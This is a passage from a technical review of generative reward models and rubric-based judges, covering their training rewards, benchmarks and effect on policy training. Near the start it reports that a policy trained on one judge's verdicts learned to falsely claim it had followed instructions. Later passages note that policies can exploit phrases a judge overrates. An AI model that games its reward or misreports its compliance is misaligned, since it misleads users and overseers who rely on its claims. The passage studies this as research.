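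The judge can also write and run short programs to check criteria such as word limits. In one test, a user asked for advice on choosing a college, with the letter p appearing at least 15 times. One response contained 16 and the other 13. ReVeR counted them with a program and scored the responses 3.10 and 2.00. Rubric-ARM, a pairwise judge without tools, had written practically the same rule but chose the wrong response in all three repeats, in either order. False claims of having followed instructions can also mislead a judge that only reads responses, but they don't change a program's count. A policy trained on Rubric-ARM's verdicts learned to claim that it had followed instructions. It did so explicitly in 56 of 541 test responses, compared with one before training, while its accuracy on the test fell from 72.1% to 63.4%.

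Liu and Wang also tested CE-RM, the judge that Hu and colleagues trained to use unified criteria. CE-RM and the basic version of ReVeR both have 4 billion parameters and write criteria from the prompt alone. Over eleven tests, ReVeR averaged 68.1% and CE-RM 64.0%, but CE-RM did better on six of them. ReVeR's lead came mainly from tests of instruction following, where programs help most.

Liu and Wang then trained the part of ReVeR that writes the criteria, rewarding it when its rubric led the judge to prefer the better response in a labelled pair. Average accuracy rose by one point, but the rubrics became less like those of human experts. On instruction-following prompts, a measure of agreement with the experts fell from 46.3 to 38.1. Two responses that meet the same hard rules tie, and ties earned no reward, so the model wrote fewer hard rules, such as a requirement to write entirely in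 Spanish, and more principles about general qualities such as accuracy. The experts had also worked from the prompt alone, so the comparison with their rubrics favours ReVeR. The decline still shows that criteria can get better at separating two responses while getting worse at describing the task.

### RightDiff: criteria from the differences

RightDiff, a pairwise judge by Chen and colleagues, first lists the differences between two responses and labels each as material or immaterial. A factual error is material, whereas length and formatting are immaterial unless the user asked for them. RightDiff then turns the material differences into criteria, assesses both responses by each criterion, and picks a winner.

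Chen and colleagues built the training examples in separate steps to discourage criteria that merely justify a preference. The model that wrote the criteria received the prompt and the list of differences, but not the responses. In use, however, RightDiff writes everything in one pass with both responses in its input.

The judge was therefore also rewarded for its reasons. Its reward was zero if it chose the wrong response. If it chose correctly, the reward depended on how many of the differences and criteria in a reference list it had found. When only the choice was rewarded, the share of correct verdicts that rested on the wrong reasons rose from 11.5% to 21.6%. With the full reward, it fell to 5.1%.

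Chen and colleagues did not compare RightDiff with CE-RM, but both models were tested on RewardBench and RM-Bench. RightDiff, with 4 billion parameters, scored 84.8% on RewardBench and 74.1% on RM-Bench, while Hu and colleagues report 89.0% and 79.8% for CE-RM. But on the chat questions in RM-Bench, RightDiff scored 71.2%, and Liu and Wang measured 69.1% for CE-RM. The test conditions may have differed, so the 2.1-point gap on chat in particular may mean little. Still, criteria from the prompt would plausibly work best in mathematics and code, where the task largely determines what a good answer needs.

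Each set of RightDiff's criteria applies to only two responses. That is enough for DPO, which Chen and colleagues used to train policies with RightDiff. In a GRPO group, RightDiff would write new criteria for each pair. It might rank A above B for accuracy and B above C for clarity, which leaves no common standard for scoring all three. Rezaei and colleagues avoid this by pooling the criteria from several pairs and applying the pooled list to the whole group.

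## Training a pointwise judge from pairwise preferences

A pointwise judge reads a single response and gives it a score, such as 7.5 out of 10. A preference label records only that one response is better than another, so it doesn't show whether the 7.5 is right.

A scalar reward model can learn directly from pairwise preferences. Its score is an output of the network, so developers can calculate how each weight affects the gap between two scores and adjust the weights to widen it. A generative judge samples its score as text at the end of an assessment, and developers cannot carry the same calculation through the sampling step. They therefore train the judge with reinforcement learning, much as they would a policy, and reward it for its assessments.

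However, a preference label describes a pair of responses, while reinforcement learning needs a reward for each assessment. If the judge gives the chosen response a 7 and the rejected response an 8, at least one score is wrong, but the label doesn't show which. One solution is to have the judge assess both responses several times and compare each score with the other response's scores. If the rejected response usually gets an 8, the 7 is too low, but if it usually gets a 5, the 7 is fine and the 8 was the mistake.

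### Choosing the pairs

Hu and colleagues built CE-RM from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an open model with 4 billion parameters, and a public collection of preference pairs from Skywork. They used only a small part of the collection:

| Step | Pairs left |
|---|---|
| Start with the Skywork collection | 80,000 |
| Keep pairs that the untrained 4B model orders correctly at most 60% of the time | 29,000 |
| Sample these to balance the types of task | 12,000 |
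| Keep pairs that Qwen3-Max orders correctly every time under at least one of three lists of criteria (for reinforcement learning) | 5,700 |
| Keep pairs that it orders correctly every time under all three lists, with steady scores (for the cold start) | 2,200 |

The first filter removes easy pairs. If the judge always orders a pair correctly, all its assessments earn the same reward and GRPO gets no training signal. But a pair can also look hard because its label is wrong, so the filter also keeps mislabelled pairs.

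Qwen3-Max helps to remove those errors. For each prompt, it wrote three lists of criteria and scored both responses three times under each list. That makes 18 assessments per pair, or 216,000 for 12,000 pairs. A list passed if all three scores for the chosen response were higher than all three for the rejected one. More than half of the pairs had no list that passed. Some of those pairs were presumably mislabeled, but in others Qwen3-Max may have been wrong. CE-RM therefore learns only from labels that match Qwen3-Max's scores. Its small dataset also took a lot of computation to produce.

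In *PaTaRM*, Jian, Ruan and colleagues (2025) train another pointwise judge on pairs, most of them also from Skywork. They had a 32-billion-parameter model judge each pair eight times and kept the pairs it got right one to six times. This removes the easiest pairs and those the model never got right, which are the most likely to have wrong labels.

Song and colleagues instead used human ratings of how much better the chosen response was. To train their judge, IRPM, they dropped pairs with only a slight preference and pairs with very long inputs, leaving about 21,000 of more than 40,000 pairs. When they kept the slight preferences, average accuracy on two benchmarks was 2.2 points lower.

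### A cold start from a larger model

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour the model already shows at least sometimes. Hu and colleagues therefore began with a cold start, in which the small model learned to imitate 2,200 examples from Qwen3-Max. Each example contains a prompt, a list of criteria, one response and an assessment of that response. The model learned to write the criteria from the prompt alone, then the assessment from the prompt, the response and the criteria.

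The examples came only from pairs that Qwen3-Max had ordered correctly in all 27 comparisons, nine under each list. For each pair, the researchers picked the list whose scores varied least between assessments, and discarded the pair if even those scores varied too much. A list that leads to scores of 8, 8 and 8.5 for the same response is probably clearer than one that leads to 6, 8 and 9.5. The researchers kept the assessment with the median score from the three made under the selected list.

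They also kept only one response from each pair, sometimes the chosen one and sometimes the rejected one. They reused the same pairs in reinforcement learning, and keeping one response prevented the model from learning in advance which response the label favoured. They selected the responses so that the scores were spread as evenly as possible over the scale. Otherwise the model might have learned that most responses get a 7 or an 8.

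The scale runs from 0 to 10 in half-point steps, the compromise described earlier between ties and unsupported precision. CE-RM learns from absolute scores only during the cold start, and those scores come from Qwen3-Max, not from human raters.

### Rewards for criteria and for assessments

During reinforcement learning, CE-RM first writes four lists of criteria for a prompt, then assesses each response twice under each list. Each training pair of responses therefore produces 4 lists and 16 assessments, or 20 outputs in all.

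Let s^c_ij be the score in the j-th assessment of the chosen response under list i, and s^r_ik the score in the k-th assessment of the rejected response under the same list. Each response gets n assessments per list, and 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false. The reward for list i is

R(list i) = (1 / n²) × Σ_j Σ_k 1[s^c_ij > s^r_ik]

This is the share of all comparisons under the list that the chosen response wins. The reward for one assessment of the chosen response is

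R(assessment ij) = F × (1 / n) × Σ_k 1[s^c_ij > s^r_ik]

where F is 1 if the assessment follows the required format and 0 if it doesn't. An assessment of the rejected response earns the share of the chosen response's scores that are higher than its own, again multiplied by F.

Suppose that under one list the chosen response scores 8 and 7.5, and the rejected response scores 6.5 and 7.5:

| | Rejected: 6.5 | Rejected: 7.5 | Reward for the chosen assessment |
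|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen: 8 | chosen wins | chosen wins | 1 |
| Chosen: 7.5 | chosen wins | tie | 0.5 |
| Reward for the rejected assessment | 1 | 0.5 | |

The chosen response wins three of the four comparisons, so the list gets a reward of 0.75. A tie gets no reward, which pushes the judge to give the two responses different scores. The judge can do this by scoring the chosen response higher or the rejected one lower, and the rewards don't favour either approach.

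### Why the advantages need three groups

GRPO would usually put all 20 outputs in one group, because they come from the same training pair. Hu and colleagues use three groups instead: the 4 lists, the 8 assessments of the chosen response and the 8 assessments of the rejected response. The model produces these three kinds of output from different inputs. A list of criteria and an assessment don't answer the same question, so it makes little sense to reinforce one because it received a higher reward than the other.

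The separation also gives the lists more influence. A list's reward is the average reward of its assessments of either response, so if every assessment has the right format, all three groups have the same mean, and pooling them would change only the standard deviation. Suppose the four lists have rewards of 1, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.5. In a group of their own, their advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Assessment rewards vary more than list rewards, because two assessments under the same list can also differ from each other. If pooling raised the standard deviation from 0.18 to 0.29, a realistic figure for these lists, the best list's advantage would drop to 0.88.

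The groups still mix different inputs, because the eight assessments of the chosen response come from four lists. A sound assessment under a poor list may therefore receive a lower reward than a careless one under a good list. Splitting the group by list would prevent this, but it would leave groups of two, where GRPO can only give advantages of 1, −1 or 0.

### More lists or more assessments

Hu and colleagues trained the judge with six combinations of lists and assessments, and measured average accuracy over five benchmarks:

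| Lists | Assessments of each response per list | Total outputs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 9 | 72.7% |
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 74.1% |
| 4 | 1 | 12 | 73.6% |
| 2 | 4 | 18 | 74.4% |
| 3 | 3 | 21 | 75.3% |
| 4 | 2 | 20 | 77.4% |

With about 20 outputs, four lists with two assessments of each response did 3 points better than two lists with four. The combination with only one list did worst. There is no other list to compare it with, so the model gets no training in writing criteria. But four lists with one assessment of each response did slightly worse than two lists with two, even though they took more outputs. A list then earns either 0 or 1, and one unlucky score can make a good list look bad. The table has one result per combination, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

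### Steadier scores

Training also made the judge more consistent. Hu and colleagues scored the same responses four times, either under one list of criteria or with a new list each time, and calculated the variance of the scores:

| Judge | Variance, same list | Variance, new lists | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, untrained | 0.621 | 1.423 | 72.8% |
| After the cold start | 0.482 | 0.893 | 76.5% |
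| CE-RM, with lists from the cold-start model | 0.227 | 0.515 | 80.0% |
| CE-RM | 0.181 | 0.441 | 81.1% |

The standard deviation fell from about 0.8 to 0.4 points with one list, and from about 1.2 to 0.7 with new lists. Accuracy on the three benchmarks used for this test rose as the variance fell. Low variance alone does not make a good judge, since a judge that gave every response a 7 would have zero variance.

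In the third row, the fully trained judge applied lists written by the cold-start model and was 3.5 points more accurate than that model. Using its own lists added only 1.1 points. So most of the improvement came from assessing responses better, although Hu and colleagues conclude from their comparison of combinations that training the criteria matters more. Both conclusions could be right if practice with many different lists also teaches the judge to apply criteria well.

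After training, a new list of criteria still raises the variance from 0.181 to 0.441, so more than half of the remaining variation comes from the criteria. This agrees with what Gerek and colleagues found for programming tasks.

### Deriving the reward from Bradley-Terry

Song and colleagues arrived at almost the same reward for assessments by a different route. They started from the Bradley-Terry formula, which applies the logistic function σ to the difference between two fixed scores. A generative judge's score varies from one assessment to the next, so they treated the scores as random and averaged the probability over all the scores the judge might give:

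P(chosen preferred to rejected) = E[σ(s^c − s^r)]

Here s^c and s^r are random scores for the chosen and rejected responses, and E denotes the average. To estimate it, the judge assesses each response G times, which gives G² possible comparisons:

P ≈ (1 / G²) × Σ_i Σ_j σ(s^c_i − s^r_j)

This sum can be divided among the assessments. The part that belongs to the i-th assessment of the chosen response is

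R_i = (1 / G) × Σ_j σ(s^c_i − s^r_j)

and the average of these rewards is the estimated probability. This is the soft version of the reward, because winning by more earns more. The hard version replaces σ with a simple count of wins:

R_i = (1 / G) × Σ_j 1[s^c_i > s^r_j]

This is CE-RM's reward for an assessment, with G in place of n. CE-RM sets the reward to zero for a format error, while IRPM subtracts 0.5. CE-RM compares only assessments written under the same list of criteria, whereas IRPM gives the judge the same general instructions for every prompt.

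Song and colleagues also tried a simpler rule that compares each score with the other response's mean. An assessment of the chosen response earns 1 if its score is above the mean for the rejected response, and −1 otherwise. For the rejected response, the score has to be below the mean for the chosen one. These are the rewards for the scores in the earlier example:

| Version | Chosen: 8 | Chosen: 7.5 | Rejected: 6.5 | Rejected: 7.5 |
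|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| Hard | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Mean | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

### Why the soft version failed

The soft version is the closest to Bradley-Terry, but it was the only one whose training collapsed. Its reward keeps growing as the score gap widens, even after the judge ranks the two responses correctly. If the judge raised the chosen response's score from 8 to 10, the soft reward would rise from 0.72 to 0.95, while the hard reward would stay at 1.

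GRPO makes this much worse. Suppose the rejected response always gets a 4 and the chosen response gets 8, 8.5, 9 and 9.5. Every chosen score is well above 4, and the soft rewards are nearly equal, between 0.982 and 0.996. But GRPO divides by their tiny standard deviation, giving advantages of −1.53, −0.20, 0.62 and 1.11, so the judge learns to avoid the 8 as if it were a serious mistake. Under the hard version, all four rewards are 1, the advantages are zero, and the judge stops changing its scores for this pair. Song and colleagues found that the soft version made the scores for the same response vary more and more during training, until training became unstable.

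The mean version gave slightly better results than the others. The hard version was stable, but its scores varied more than the mean version's. Song and colleagues attribute this to comparing each score with individual scores, which may be flukes. They also tested a stricter rule that used a confidence interval around the other response's mean, but so few assessments met it that the judge had little to learn from.

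As the table shows, the mean version does not distinguish between the four assessments in the example, although one chosen score ties with a rejected one. Song and colleagues made it stricter by adding a margin. When people had rated the chosen response "much better" rather than "better", scores had to clear the other response's mean by more than 1 point. With that margin, only the 6.5 in the example would earn a positive reward. The margin raised average accuracy on two benchmarks from 72.9% to 74.0%.

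### Rewards that depend on the gap

PaTaRM also compares each score with the other response's mean score, but gives a larger reward when the gap is wider. In the version that Jian and colleagues recommend, a score on the right side of the mean receives 1.2 if the gap is at most 2 points and 1.4 if it is larger. A score on the wrong side receives nothing. When they instead used a constant reward of 1.3 for any score on the right side, training collapsed in its later stages for the judge with 8 billion parameters. They argue that a judge that receives the full reward for a tiny gap can rely on superficial cues, and that the gap then shrinks until noise can reverse it.

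That explanation seems incomplete. GRPO's advantages don't depend on the level or scale of the rewards, so rewards of 1.3 and 0 have the same effect as 1 and −1. The constant reward is therefore essentially IRPM's mean version without a margin. Song and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter base model with that version and raised its average accuracy on two benchmarks from 67.6% to 72.9%. They did not report a collapse. Their data and settings were different, so the constant reward may cause problems only in combination with something else.

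The two studies' findings also appear to conflict on whether to reward wide gaps. A likely explanation is that PaTaRM's reward stops growing once the gap exceeds 2 points, while IRPM's soft reward never quite stops growing.

PaTaRM also differs from CE-RM in its criteria. It starts from fixed criteria for each type of task, such as usefulness for chat, and the judge adds one to three more after reading the response. In one example, a user wanted a very easy way to clean a showerhead. The judge gave 8.3 to an answer that recommended soaking it in vinegar and 4.8 to one that recommended a brush. It scored both on usefulness, simplicity and safety, but scored only the brush answer on comprehensiveness, giving it a 4. The vinegar answer scored higher on all three shared criteria, so it would probably have won without the comprehensiveness score too. If two answers were closer, a criterion applied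 to only one of them could decide the result.

Jian and colleagues also tested the effect of wrong labels by reversing half of them at random, which leaves no information about which response is better. A pairwise judge's accuracy fell from 81.4% to chance (49.9%). PaTaRM's accuracy also dropped but then partly recovered. Since it could not have learned anything from these labels, it must have kept some of its earlier ability. With only 20% of the labels reversed, the pairwise judge ended up at 87.2%, about the same as with clean labels, so PaTaRM's resistance to errors may matter only when labels are very poor.

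### Training the criteria writer and the judge in turn

CE-RM trains one model jointly to write criteria and apply them. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses two 8-billion-parameter models. One writes a rubric from the prompt, and the other judges whether a response meets each criterion. The score is a weighted average of the verdicts, in which hard rules count three times as much as general principles.

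Yes-or-no verdicts often produce ties, so the method uses the judge's probabilities instead. Each criterion contributes the probability of "true" minus the probability of "false", multiplied by the criterion's weight. For example, a hard rule might have a weight of 0.75 and a principle a weight of 0.25. If the judge gives two responses a 95% probability of meeting the rule, but gives one a 60% probability of meeting the principle and the other 90%, their scores are 0.725 and 0.875. With yes-or-no verdicts, both would score 1.

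Jiang and colleagues tested whether these differences mean anything by replacing the probabilities with random numbers. On InfoBench, the real probabilities broke 98 of 140 ties correctly, compared with 63 for the random numbers. On IFBench, they broke 68 of 115 correctly, almost no better than the random numbers' 67. But unlike the random numbers, they left nearly all the verdicts that were already correct unchanged.

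Both models begin with supervised training, in which the judge learns from verdicts by GPT-5-mini. They then take turns in reinforcement learning, using only preference pairs:

1. **The judge learns while the rubric writer stays fixed.** The judge scores both responses several times. A score earns 1 if it is on the right side of the other response's mean, and 0 otherwise. Because the writer doesn't change, developers can generate all the rubrics in advance.
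2. **The rubric writer learns while the judge stays fixed.** The writer produces several rubrics for a prompt, and the judge scores both responses under each one. A rubric earns 1 if the preferred response scores higher and −1 if it doesn't. If the successful rubrics have at least five criteria on average, the shortest of them earns 1.1.

The small bonus discourages long, repetitive rubrics. Removing it lowered average accuracy from 73.1% to 72.3%. The models go through this cycle three times, with new pairs each time.

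Training the models in turns gives each one a fixed target. In CE-RM, a list of criteria may receive a lower reward than a similar earlier list because the judge has since changed. But CE-RM's rewards for criteria are more detailed, since each list is rewarded for a share of four comparisons, while a RUBRIC-ARROW rubric simply succeeds or fails. Jiang and colleagues also put the assessments of both responses in one group even though their inputs differ, which CE-RM avoids.

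A rubric writer trained with this kind of reward may learn to write criteria that separate responses but describe the task poorly. Liu and Wang saw this in ReVeR, whose writer produced fewer hard rules because such rules often led to ties. RUBRIC-ARROW's probabilities make ties less common, which should reduce the problem. Its rubrics could still get worse in other ways.

Jiang and colleagues also worked out why comparing a score with an average helps. Suppose the judge's scores for each response vary around a true mean, with independent, normally distributed errors of the same size. Let Δ be the difference between the two means, σ the standard deviation of the errors and n the number of assessments of each response. The probability that a score falls on the right side of the other response's average is then

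Φ(Δ / (σ × √(1 + 1/n)))

where Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable is below a given value. If Δ equals σ, a comparison with a single score is right 76% of the time, and a comparison with the average of four is right 81% of the time. Even an unlimited number of assessments would raise this only to 84%, because the score being tested still has its own error. This calculation supports averaging, but it compares the mean with one opposing score, not with CE-RM's share of wins over several. Their proof that training converges also has a limit: it covers each model while the other stays fixed, not the whole cycle.

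### What pairwise labels leave open

As with Bradley-Terry training, none of these rewards determines how high or low the scores for a given prompt should be overall. A judge could give an excellent proof a 6 and a mediocre email an 8 and still order every labelled pair correctly.

The level does move in practice. Jian and colleagues tracked the average scores that the 8-billion-parameter version of PaTaRM gave to the same benchmark responses during training:

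| Training step | Chosen responses | Rejected responses | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.77 | 4.54 | 3.22 |
| 64 | 6.33 | 2.55 | 3.78 |
| 112 | 5.91 | 1.79 | 4.12 |
| 160 | 6.66 | 2.04 | 4.62 |

They present these figures as evidence that the judge did not widen the gap by inflating its scores. The figures support that, but also show that a score of 6 meant something different at step 112 than at the start. The 14-billion-parameter version's scores for the chosen responses also fell, from 7.91 to 6.74.

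This drift is mostly harmless for GRPO, because a shift that affects the whole group cancels out. It matters when developers compare scores across prompts. If they save only responses scoring at least 8 for later training, they may discard good proofs and keep mediocre emails. If they track a policy's progress by its average score, a change in the mix of prompts can look like an improvement.

Pairwise labels also largely don't determine the spacing of the scores, although GRPO depends on it. In the earlier example about sleep, the hard version would reward the judge equally for giving the second response a 5 or a 7. The spacing also matters when developers add another reward of fixed size, such as a penalty for length. If the judge spreads its scores over 4 points on one prompt and half a point on another, the same penalty may hardly matter on the first and determine the order of the responses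 on the second. IRPM's margin gives the judge some information about the spacing of the scores, since it uses people's ratings of how much better one response is than the other, but it cannot determine their overall level.

Song and colleagues describe IRPM's training as calibrating a consistent scoring standard, but in their more detailed explanation they say only that it encourages scores that rank responses consistently for a fixed prompt. Anything that keeps scores comparable between prompts has to come from elsewhere. IRPM's instructions define each part of the scale, with 8 to 10 for a nearly flawless response and 1 to 4 for a largely unhelpful one. CE-RM has Qwen3-Max's scores from the cold start. A penalty for drifting from the starting model also helps preserve whatever scale the judge began with. These all influence the scores, but no training reward depends on whether a 7 means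 the same on two prompts. Unified criteria don't solve this either, because each prompt has its own set.

Hu and colleagues suggest, but did not test, adding a few responses with reliable absolute scores as anchors. If experts had given a response a 6, the judge could earn a reward for scoring it close to 6 as well as for putting the pair in the right order. An anchor would set the level directly only for its own prompt, and the judge would have to generalise to the others. The experts would also have to agree on what a 6 means for a proof and for a poem. Training on pairs was meant to avoid this kind of costly annotation, though a small set of anchors would need far less of it than scoring every response.

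## Whether better judges produce better trained models

A judge such as CE-RM may rank responses correctly on a benchmark without improving a policy that trains on its scores. Developers need a judge that improves the policy, but they usually test only how well it ranks responses, because scoring a few thousand labelled responses takes far less compute than training a policy.

### What the benchmarks test

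Hu and colleagues tested CE-RM on the original RewardBench, which has become fairly easy, and on four other benchmarks. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) lists the sizes of those four, and *FastGuide* (2026) describes how the good and bad responses differ in three of them.

| Benchmark | Contents | What the judge has to do |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 1,865 prompts, mostly with four responses | Find the one good response, in factuality, precise instructions, mathematics, safety and relevance; a sixth category tests ties |
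| RM-Bench | 1,327 prompts, each with three good and three bad responses | Notice a small but decisive error and ignore style, in chat, code, mathematics and safety |
| PPE Correctness | 2,555 prompts, each with 32 responses | Separate right from wrong answers to questions from existing tests of knowledge, mathematics, code and instruction following |
| JudgeBench | 620 pairs | Pick the correct one of two answers by the same model, in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code |

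*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) takes about 70% of its prompts from unpublished conversations between people and chatbots, so that reward models will not have seen them before. Random guessing would score 25% in most categories. The ties category contains questions such as "Name a color of the rainbow", which has seven right answers. The judge should score every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be wider than the spread among the right ones. This is the only part of the four benchmarks that tests the spacing of scores, which matters for GRPO.

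The benchmark labels are fairly reliable because many of them rest on facts. PPE Correctness and JudgeBench consist entirely of questions with checkable answers. But developers need judges mainly for tasks without checkable answers, such as writing a letter of condolence, and a judge's accuracy on physics questions is weak evidence of how well it evaluates letters.

### How the judges score

CE-RM does better on average than the other pointwise judges that Hu and colleagues list with results on all five benchmarks:

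| Judge | Training examples | Average | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | JudgeBench | RM-Bench | PPE Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompassJudger-1, 32B | 900,000 | 56.5 | 81.2 | 56.5 | 42.3 | 54.4 | 48.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | not given | 71.2 | 80.7 | 75.9 | 66.9 | 70.8 | 61.9 |
| TIR-Judge-Zero, 8B | 26,000 | 73.8 | 81.4 | 73.4 | 67.5 | 76.3 | 70.3 |
| CE-RM, 4B | 5,700 | 77.4 | 89.0 | 74.6 | 73.7 | 79.8 | 69.7 |
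| CE-RM, average of four assessments | 5,700 | 80.2 | 90.0 | 76.3 | 76.3 | 83.2 | 75.0 |

Pairwise judges have no overall average here because the format of RewardBench 2 doesn't suit them. On the other four benchmarks, RRM-32B, the larger judge from *Reward Reasoning Model*, averages 79.3% in Hu and colleagues' figures. CE-RM averages 78.1% with an eighth of the parameters. Song and colleagues list higher published scores for RRM-32B, which would raise its average to 82.0%. On PPE Correctness, for example, they list 75.3%, while Hu and colleagues measured 67.9%. A gap of 2 or 3 points between judges therefore means little, since the same judge's score can differ by 7 points between two papers.

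IRPM also comes close to the pairwise judges but does not beat the best of them. Its 32-billion-parameter version averaged 77.2% on Song and colleagues' four benchmarks, compared with 81.8% for a J1 model of the same size. Averaging eight judgements per response almost closed that gap. On RM-Bench and JudgeBench, IRPM scored 77.1%, compared with 71.6% for a scalar model trained on the same data.

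Jiang and colleagues used a different mix of ten tests, mostly of chat and instruction following. RUBRIC-ARROW averaged 73.1%, or 75.6% when taking a vote over five runs for each pair. RM-R1, a pairwise judge four times its size, reached 74.0% with a single run.

In newer results, these judges compare less well with scalar models. *Skill-RM* (2026) reports that Skywork-Reward-V2, a scalar model with 8 billion parameters, averages 85.6% on RewardBench 2, RM-Bench and JudgeBench, while CE-RM averages 76.0%. The best generative judge in that comparison, Skill-RM with 27 billion parameters, averages 86.2%, only 0.6 points more than the much smaller scalar model. Size does not fully explain CE-RM's deficit. A scalar Skywork-Reward-V2 model with 4 billion parameters, from the same Qwen3 family as CE-RM, scored 75.5% on RewardBench 2 in Malik and colleagues' tests, while CE-RM scored 74.6%. Neither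 Hu and colleagues nor Song and colleagues included Skywork-Reward-V2 in their comparisons.

### How well accuracy predicts training

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) tested whether more accurate reward models produce better policies. They trained ten scalar models from the same base, reversing a different share of the preference labels for each. They then used each model in turn as the true reward, standing in for human preferences, and treated the other nine as imperfect copies of it. They optimised a policy against each copy and measured the gain in true reward as a fraction of the gain from training on the true reward itself. If training on the true reward raises the true score by 10 and training on a copy raises it by 6, the copy gets 0.6.

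A reward model's accuracy predicted the resulting policy's performance moderately well. The rank correlation (1 means the same order, 0 means no relation) was 0.75 when the reward model only picked the best of several responses, and 0.61 after reinforcement learning with PPO. But reward models with similar accuracy could produce quite different policies. Under PPO, accuracy on mathematics prompts had a correlation of only 0.15 with the policies' mathematical performance, compared with 0.31 for accuracy on safety prompts. Measuring accuracy with more responses per prompt made it a better predictor, even for the same annotation budget, which supports the newer benchmarks' use of larger response sets.

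These reward models differed mainly in their label noise, so they were more alike than real judges are. *R-Align* (2026) describes a case with two real judges. Qwen3-14B, an ordinary language model used as a judge, and RRM-32B had comparable scores on three benchmarks. Each then provided the reward for training a Qwen3-8B policy under the same conditions. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with RRM-32B collapsed on outside tests while the one trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving.

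Part of the explanation may be that the responses in benchmarks differ from those a reward model scores when it is used to train a policy. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that during this training, the reward model scores only the current policy's responses to the training prompts. Yet when Wen and colleagues rebuilt their test set with responses from the model they were about to train, accuracy did not become a consistently better predictor of the trained model's performance.

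Some errors also do more harm than others. Confusing two terrible answers does no harm if the policy never writes them, but if a judge overrates a phrase that the policy can add to any response, the policy may learn to add it everywhere. A benchmark counts both errors equally. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proposes accuracy measures that account for this difference in harm. They usually predicted policy performance better than plain accuracy did, though the correlation could still be weak.

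The right judge also depends on the policy being trained. Malik and colleagues found that performance can fall significantly when the reward model and the policy come from different model families, so it is risky to choose a reward model only by its leaderboard rank.

### Policies trained with CE-RM

Hu and colleagues therefore also trained policies. They trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO for 250 steps, using 50,000 prompts from the public dataset Tulu 3. They repeated the training with CE-RM, CompassJudger-1, and a version of their own judge that writes its criteria after reading each response. They measured the results with Arena-Hard, in which a strong language model judges answers to difficult requests from real users, with a correction for style. Version 2 of Arena-Hard has separate parts for hard prompts and creative writing.

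| Policy | Arena-Hard v0.1 | v2, hard prompts | v2, creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 66.5 | 9.8 | 14.4 |
| Qwen3-14B, for comparison | 77.4 | 17.1 | 24.7 |
| **Groups of 4 responses** | | | |
| CompassJudger-1, 32B | 75.0 | 13.4 | 27.1 |
| Judge without unified criteria | 71.0 | 12.9 | 37.6 |
| CE-RM | 75.7 | 16.3 | 42.9 |
| CE-RM, average of four assessments | 78.3 | 17.6 | 48.0 |
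| **Groups of 8 responses** | | | |
| CompassJudger-1, 32B | 74.7 | 13.6 | 39.4 |
| Judge without unified criteria | 72.1 | 13.5 | 39.9 |
| CE-RM | 77.6 | 18.2 | 49.1 |

With groups of eight, training with CE-RM raised the policy's score from 66.5 to 77.6 on v0.1 and from 14.4 to 49.1 in creative writing. Training with the judge that lacked unified criteria raised it to only 72.1 and 39.9. The two judges had similar training, and the scores' error ranges, about 2 points either way, do not overlap. This is better evidence for unified criteria than the gains of 0.3 to 1.5 points with Qwen3-Max. However, the error ranges cover only the evaluation, so a second training run might turn out differently.

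The comparison with CompassJudger-1 illustrates how loosely a judge's benchmark scores are related to the quality of the policy it trains. CE-RM's benchmark average is 21 points higher. With groups of four, the policy trained with CE-RM is clearly better at creative writing, but on v0.1 the two policies are nearly tied, at 75.7 and 75.0. CompassJudger-1 also produced a better policy on v0.1 than the judge without unified criteria did, at both group sizes.

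Averaging four assessments of each response helped about as much as doubling the group from four responses to eight. Averaging takes 16 assessments per prompt, while the larger group takes only 8 but requires the policy to write twice as many responses.

The final grader is also a language model. This matters most in creative writing, where a policy ended up with twice the score of a model nearly twice its size. The policy may have learned to write better stories, or just stories that language models rate highly, and Hu and colleagues did not have people compare them. The correction for style can remove some of the benefit of length and formatting, but not the benefit of using a kind of metaphor that these models rate highly.

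They also trained no policy with a scalar or pairwise reward model, so the experiment supports CE-RM over two other pointwise judges but does not show whether Skywork-Reward-V2 would have done as well with less computation. CE-RM and the policy both come from the Qwen3 family, which is a favourable pairing by Malik and colleagues' account.

### Policies trained with IRPM and RUBRIC-ARROW

Song and colleagues compared IRPM with scalar and pairwise reward models. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on WebInstruct, a set of questions from many subjects, and tested it on parts of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. Training with IRPM raised the model's accuracy from 47.9% to 54.0%, more than training with either RRM-32B or an older scalar Skywork model with 27 billion parameters. With four judgements per response, IRPM reached 56.6% and also beat RM-R1. This used as much computation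 as the pairwise judges, since RRM compared each of eight responses with four others, or 32 comparisons per prompt.

RRM-32B has higher published scores than IRPM on RewardBench, RM-Bench, JudgeBench and PPE Correctness, but it produced the weaker policy. This may be partly because of how its verdicts were converted into rewards, which pairwise benchmarks don't test.

A larger policy, Qwen2.5-14B, improved from 53.3% to 65.0% on MMLU-Pro and from 31.3% to 44.9% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Training on the correct answers, with four times as much data, gave 66.6% and 43.4%. These tests have the advantage that no language model's preferences affect the scores. But they do not measure open-ended writing, and a rule could have supplied the reward.

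Jiang and colleagues tested both kinds of task. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO and several reward models, then used IFEval, where programs check whether a response follows instructions, and AlpacaEval, which a language model grades. The IFEval column averages its four scores:

| Reward model | IFEval | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, corrected for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 77.3 | 33.5 | 36.2 |
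| Skywork (scalar) | 77.9 | 50.5 | 45.6 |
| RM-R1 (pairwise) | 78.4 | 53.2 | 42.7 |
| RIFL (rubrics) | 78.6 | 47.8 | 42.4 |
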